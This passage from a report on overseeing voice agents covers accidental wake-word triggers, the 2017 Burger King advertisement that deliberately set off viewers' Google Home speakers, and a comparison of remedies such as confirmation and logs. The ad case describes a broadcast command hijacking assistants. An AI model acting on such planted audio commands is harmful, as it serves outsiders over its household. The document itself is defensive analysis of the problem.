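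People may notice an agent and still not object to it. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, most bystanders said they would do something if someone's glasses were recording them, most often move out of view. But about 35% would accept it in a professional setting, compared with 10–15% elsewhere. For example, a junior employee who sees the light on her manager's glasses may not ask him to stop, even though she knows she could be recorded.

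### When a device mistakes what it hears

Smart speakers have to detect when someone is addressing them. An Echo scores how closely nearby sound matches its wake word, from 0 to 1. On the model that Schönherr and colleagues examined, a score above 0.57 woke the device. The cut-off fell to 0.43 during music or a phone call, presumably because commands are harder to pick out over other sound. The cut-off is a criterion like a human listener's, and lowering it catches more real commands but also causes more false alarms. The speaker also has a base-rate problem, since people in a living room are nearly always talking to each other and not to it.

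Schönherr and colleagues looked for false alarms by putting 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and attaching a light sensor to each smart speaker's indicator light. They played 13 days' worth of American television, news and recorded speech twice, then replayed every suspicious passage ten times. They excluded passages in which someone said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

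"Alexa" had about 100 accidental triggers, Microsoft's "Cortana" nearly 200, and Apple's "Hey Siri" only eight or nine. Many came from similar-sounding phrases, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri", but a car horn in *The Simpsons* also triggered an Echo. The major companies run a second check on their own servers, which missed about half the accidental triggers for some wake words but only 8 of Cortana's 197. Even when this check caught the mistake, an Echo had already uploaded at least a second or two of speech, and when it didn't, the device could easily send ten seconds or more.

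Those speakers are at least six years old, and few homes have the television on day and night, so the counts don't show how often a current device activates by mistake in a typical home. A false activation in 2020 typically led to a puzzling answer or an unwanted recording, but an assistant that keeps listening after its wake word and can book a holiday could also act on the conversation that follows.

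#### The Whopper advertisement

In April 2017, Burger King ran a television advertisement designed to trigger viewers' smart speakers. *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes an employee saying that 15 seconds isn't long enough to explain what is in a Whopper, then asking, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" According to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list*, Google Home speakers near the television then read out the first lines of the burger's Wikipedia entry.

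Pranksters rewrote the entry to list "toenails" and "cyanide" among the ingredients, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement within hours ("a handful", according to Silicon Republic's *OK Google, did Burger King just give you a flame-grilled burn?*, 2017). The headline of Roberts's *Burger King’s Scheme to Turn On Google Home* (2017) calls the stunt outrageous but not illegal.

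The Google speakers made the reverse of the mistake that most research on synthetic voices examines, in which a person takes a machine for a human. They responded to a real human voice, but treated a recording as a live request and an advertiser as a member of the household. Their reply was just as hard to attribute. Someone walking in from the hall would have heard Google's voice answer a burger company's request with text written by anonymous Wikipedia editors.

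A broadcast can trigger voice agents unintentionally. Earlier that year, a San Diego news presenter read out a story about a child and an Echo, and several viewers' Echo speakers started ordering dollhouses and cookies.

According to Schönherr and colleagues, Amazon's defence was a list of acoustic fingerprints, which are short numerical summaries of known recordings. The Echo they examined stored 50 of them, mostly for Amazon's own current advertisements, and Amazon's servers checked a larger set. If a live broadcast woke thousands of speakers at once, Amazon could also recognise the shared sound and stop them all. This second method only works for broadcasts, because a message played to a single speaker doesn't wake many speakers at once. A voice profile (a stored description of a user's voice) doesn't solve that problem, because a recording or a similar voice can fool it. The fingerprints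 also create a privacy risk, because the Echo reported its matches to Amazon, which could in principle use them to work out what people watch.

### Which remedy answers which question

The table compares five ways a household or clinic can make a voice agent easier to oversee, using the four questions from the start of this report. The comparisons are judgements about how each remedy works, since no study seems to have compared them in a shared room.

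| Remedy | What makes the sound? | Live response? | Who or what chose the words? | On whose behalf? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent audible mark | Yes, whenever it speaks | No | No | No |
| Distinct voice for each agent | Only for people who know the voices | No | Separates one agent from another | Only if people know whom each voice serves |
| Spoken statement of the principal | Only if it mentions AI | No | No | Yes |
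| Confirmation before consequential acts | Not by itself | Yes, if the reply depends on the answer | No | Only if it names the account or person |
| Logs | Yes, later | Yes, later | Yes, if they include the agent's instructions and output | Yes, if they record who deployed it |

People can answer all four questions only by reading the logs, which happens too late to help anyone in the room. An audible mark, such as the robotic buzz discussed in the section on disclosure, is the most useful for the sister because she hears it whenever she comes in. But it would not help her decide whether the agent works for the doctor or for a company that sells laxatives. The agent could tell her by repeating "This is the clinic's AI assistant" when somebody new arrives. The European Commission already expects a notice for each new person who interacts with a system, but a relative who only sits and listens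 might not count as interacting.

Distinct voices help when several agents share a room, as when a doctor's AI scribe and the assistant on a patient's phone both join a consultation. But people can only learn which voice is which if they hear the same few voices regularly, as a family does at home. A patient who visits once a year can't learn the clinic's voices.

#### Asking before acting

Confirmation is the best protection against the Whopper problem because it makes the agent check for a live person. If a speaker had asked the San Diego viewers, "Do you want me to order a dollhouse?", the newsreader would not have answered. An advertiser could record a well-timed "yes", so the agent should ask a question the advertiser can't predict, such as which of two delivery dates the person prefers. Callers use much the same test to tell whether they are talking to a soundboard.

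It also gives bystanders a moment to object. If the agent says, "I'm about to move the procedure to Tuesday. Is that right?", both sisters know that something is about to happen, even if neither knows what is speaking.

A guest or a six-year-old can say yes to a voice agent as easily as the owner can, so a large purchase ought to need approval on the owner's phone as well. Asking for confirmation at the moment of action would also defeat the purpose of some services. Someone who asks Alexa+ to buy an air purifier when the price falls, for example, won't want to confirm the purchase at 3 a.m. The agent could instead get clear permission in advance, then announce the purchase in the morning while the user can still cancel it.

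#### The costs

People get used to sounds that rarely matter. If a smart speaker chimed each time it activated, and the television activated it several times a day, the household would soon ignore the chime even when it mattered. Fewer interruptions should help. *Overhearing LLM Agents* cites a study in which an agent that waited for the user to start it became active only a fifth as often as one that was always on. But an agent that waits for the user can't warn a doctor about a dose she hasn't thought to check.

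There is little evidence about how annoying people find recording alerts. Wang and colleagues' survey found that sound alerts were the most popular addition to the glasses' recording light among bystanders (71.7%), and 58.6% of wearers supported them too. But people who approve of a beep in a questionnaire may find it harder to live with in an office where six colleagues wear the glasses. After interviewing ten pairs of designers and experienced users, the same researchers concluded that a notice visible enough to inform bystanders also disrupts the occasion. A combination of signals may be necessary anyway, because people looking away will miss a light and people wearing headphones will miss a chime. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) argues for designing with such bystanders in mind.

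Logs raise the most awkward problem, since a complete record of what an agent did includes what everybody nearby said. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (2026) proposes an assistant, CONCORD, that checks who is speaking and captures only its owner's voice. If Bob is talking to Alice, Bob's assistant keeps his half of the conversation and may request missing details from Alice's assistant if their relationship allows it. This protects Alice, but it makes the assistant's mistakes harder to explain. If Alice said "not Thursday" and Bob's assistant booked Thursday, the record of Bob's half may not show the error.

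Clinics face the same conflict. NHS England allows staff to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, unless they need to keep them longer to monitor the tool. This limits how much of a patient's private conversation is stored, but it also means that approval by the doctor who overlooked "6 a.m." in the notes lets staff delete the evidence of what the agent picked up. The clinic could instead keep the recording and transcript for a few weeks, giving the patient time to read the summary and her sister time to compare it with the letter.
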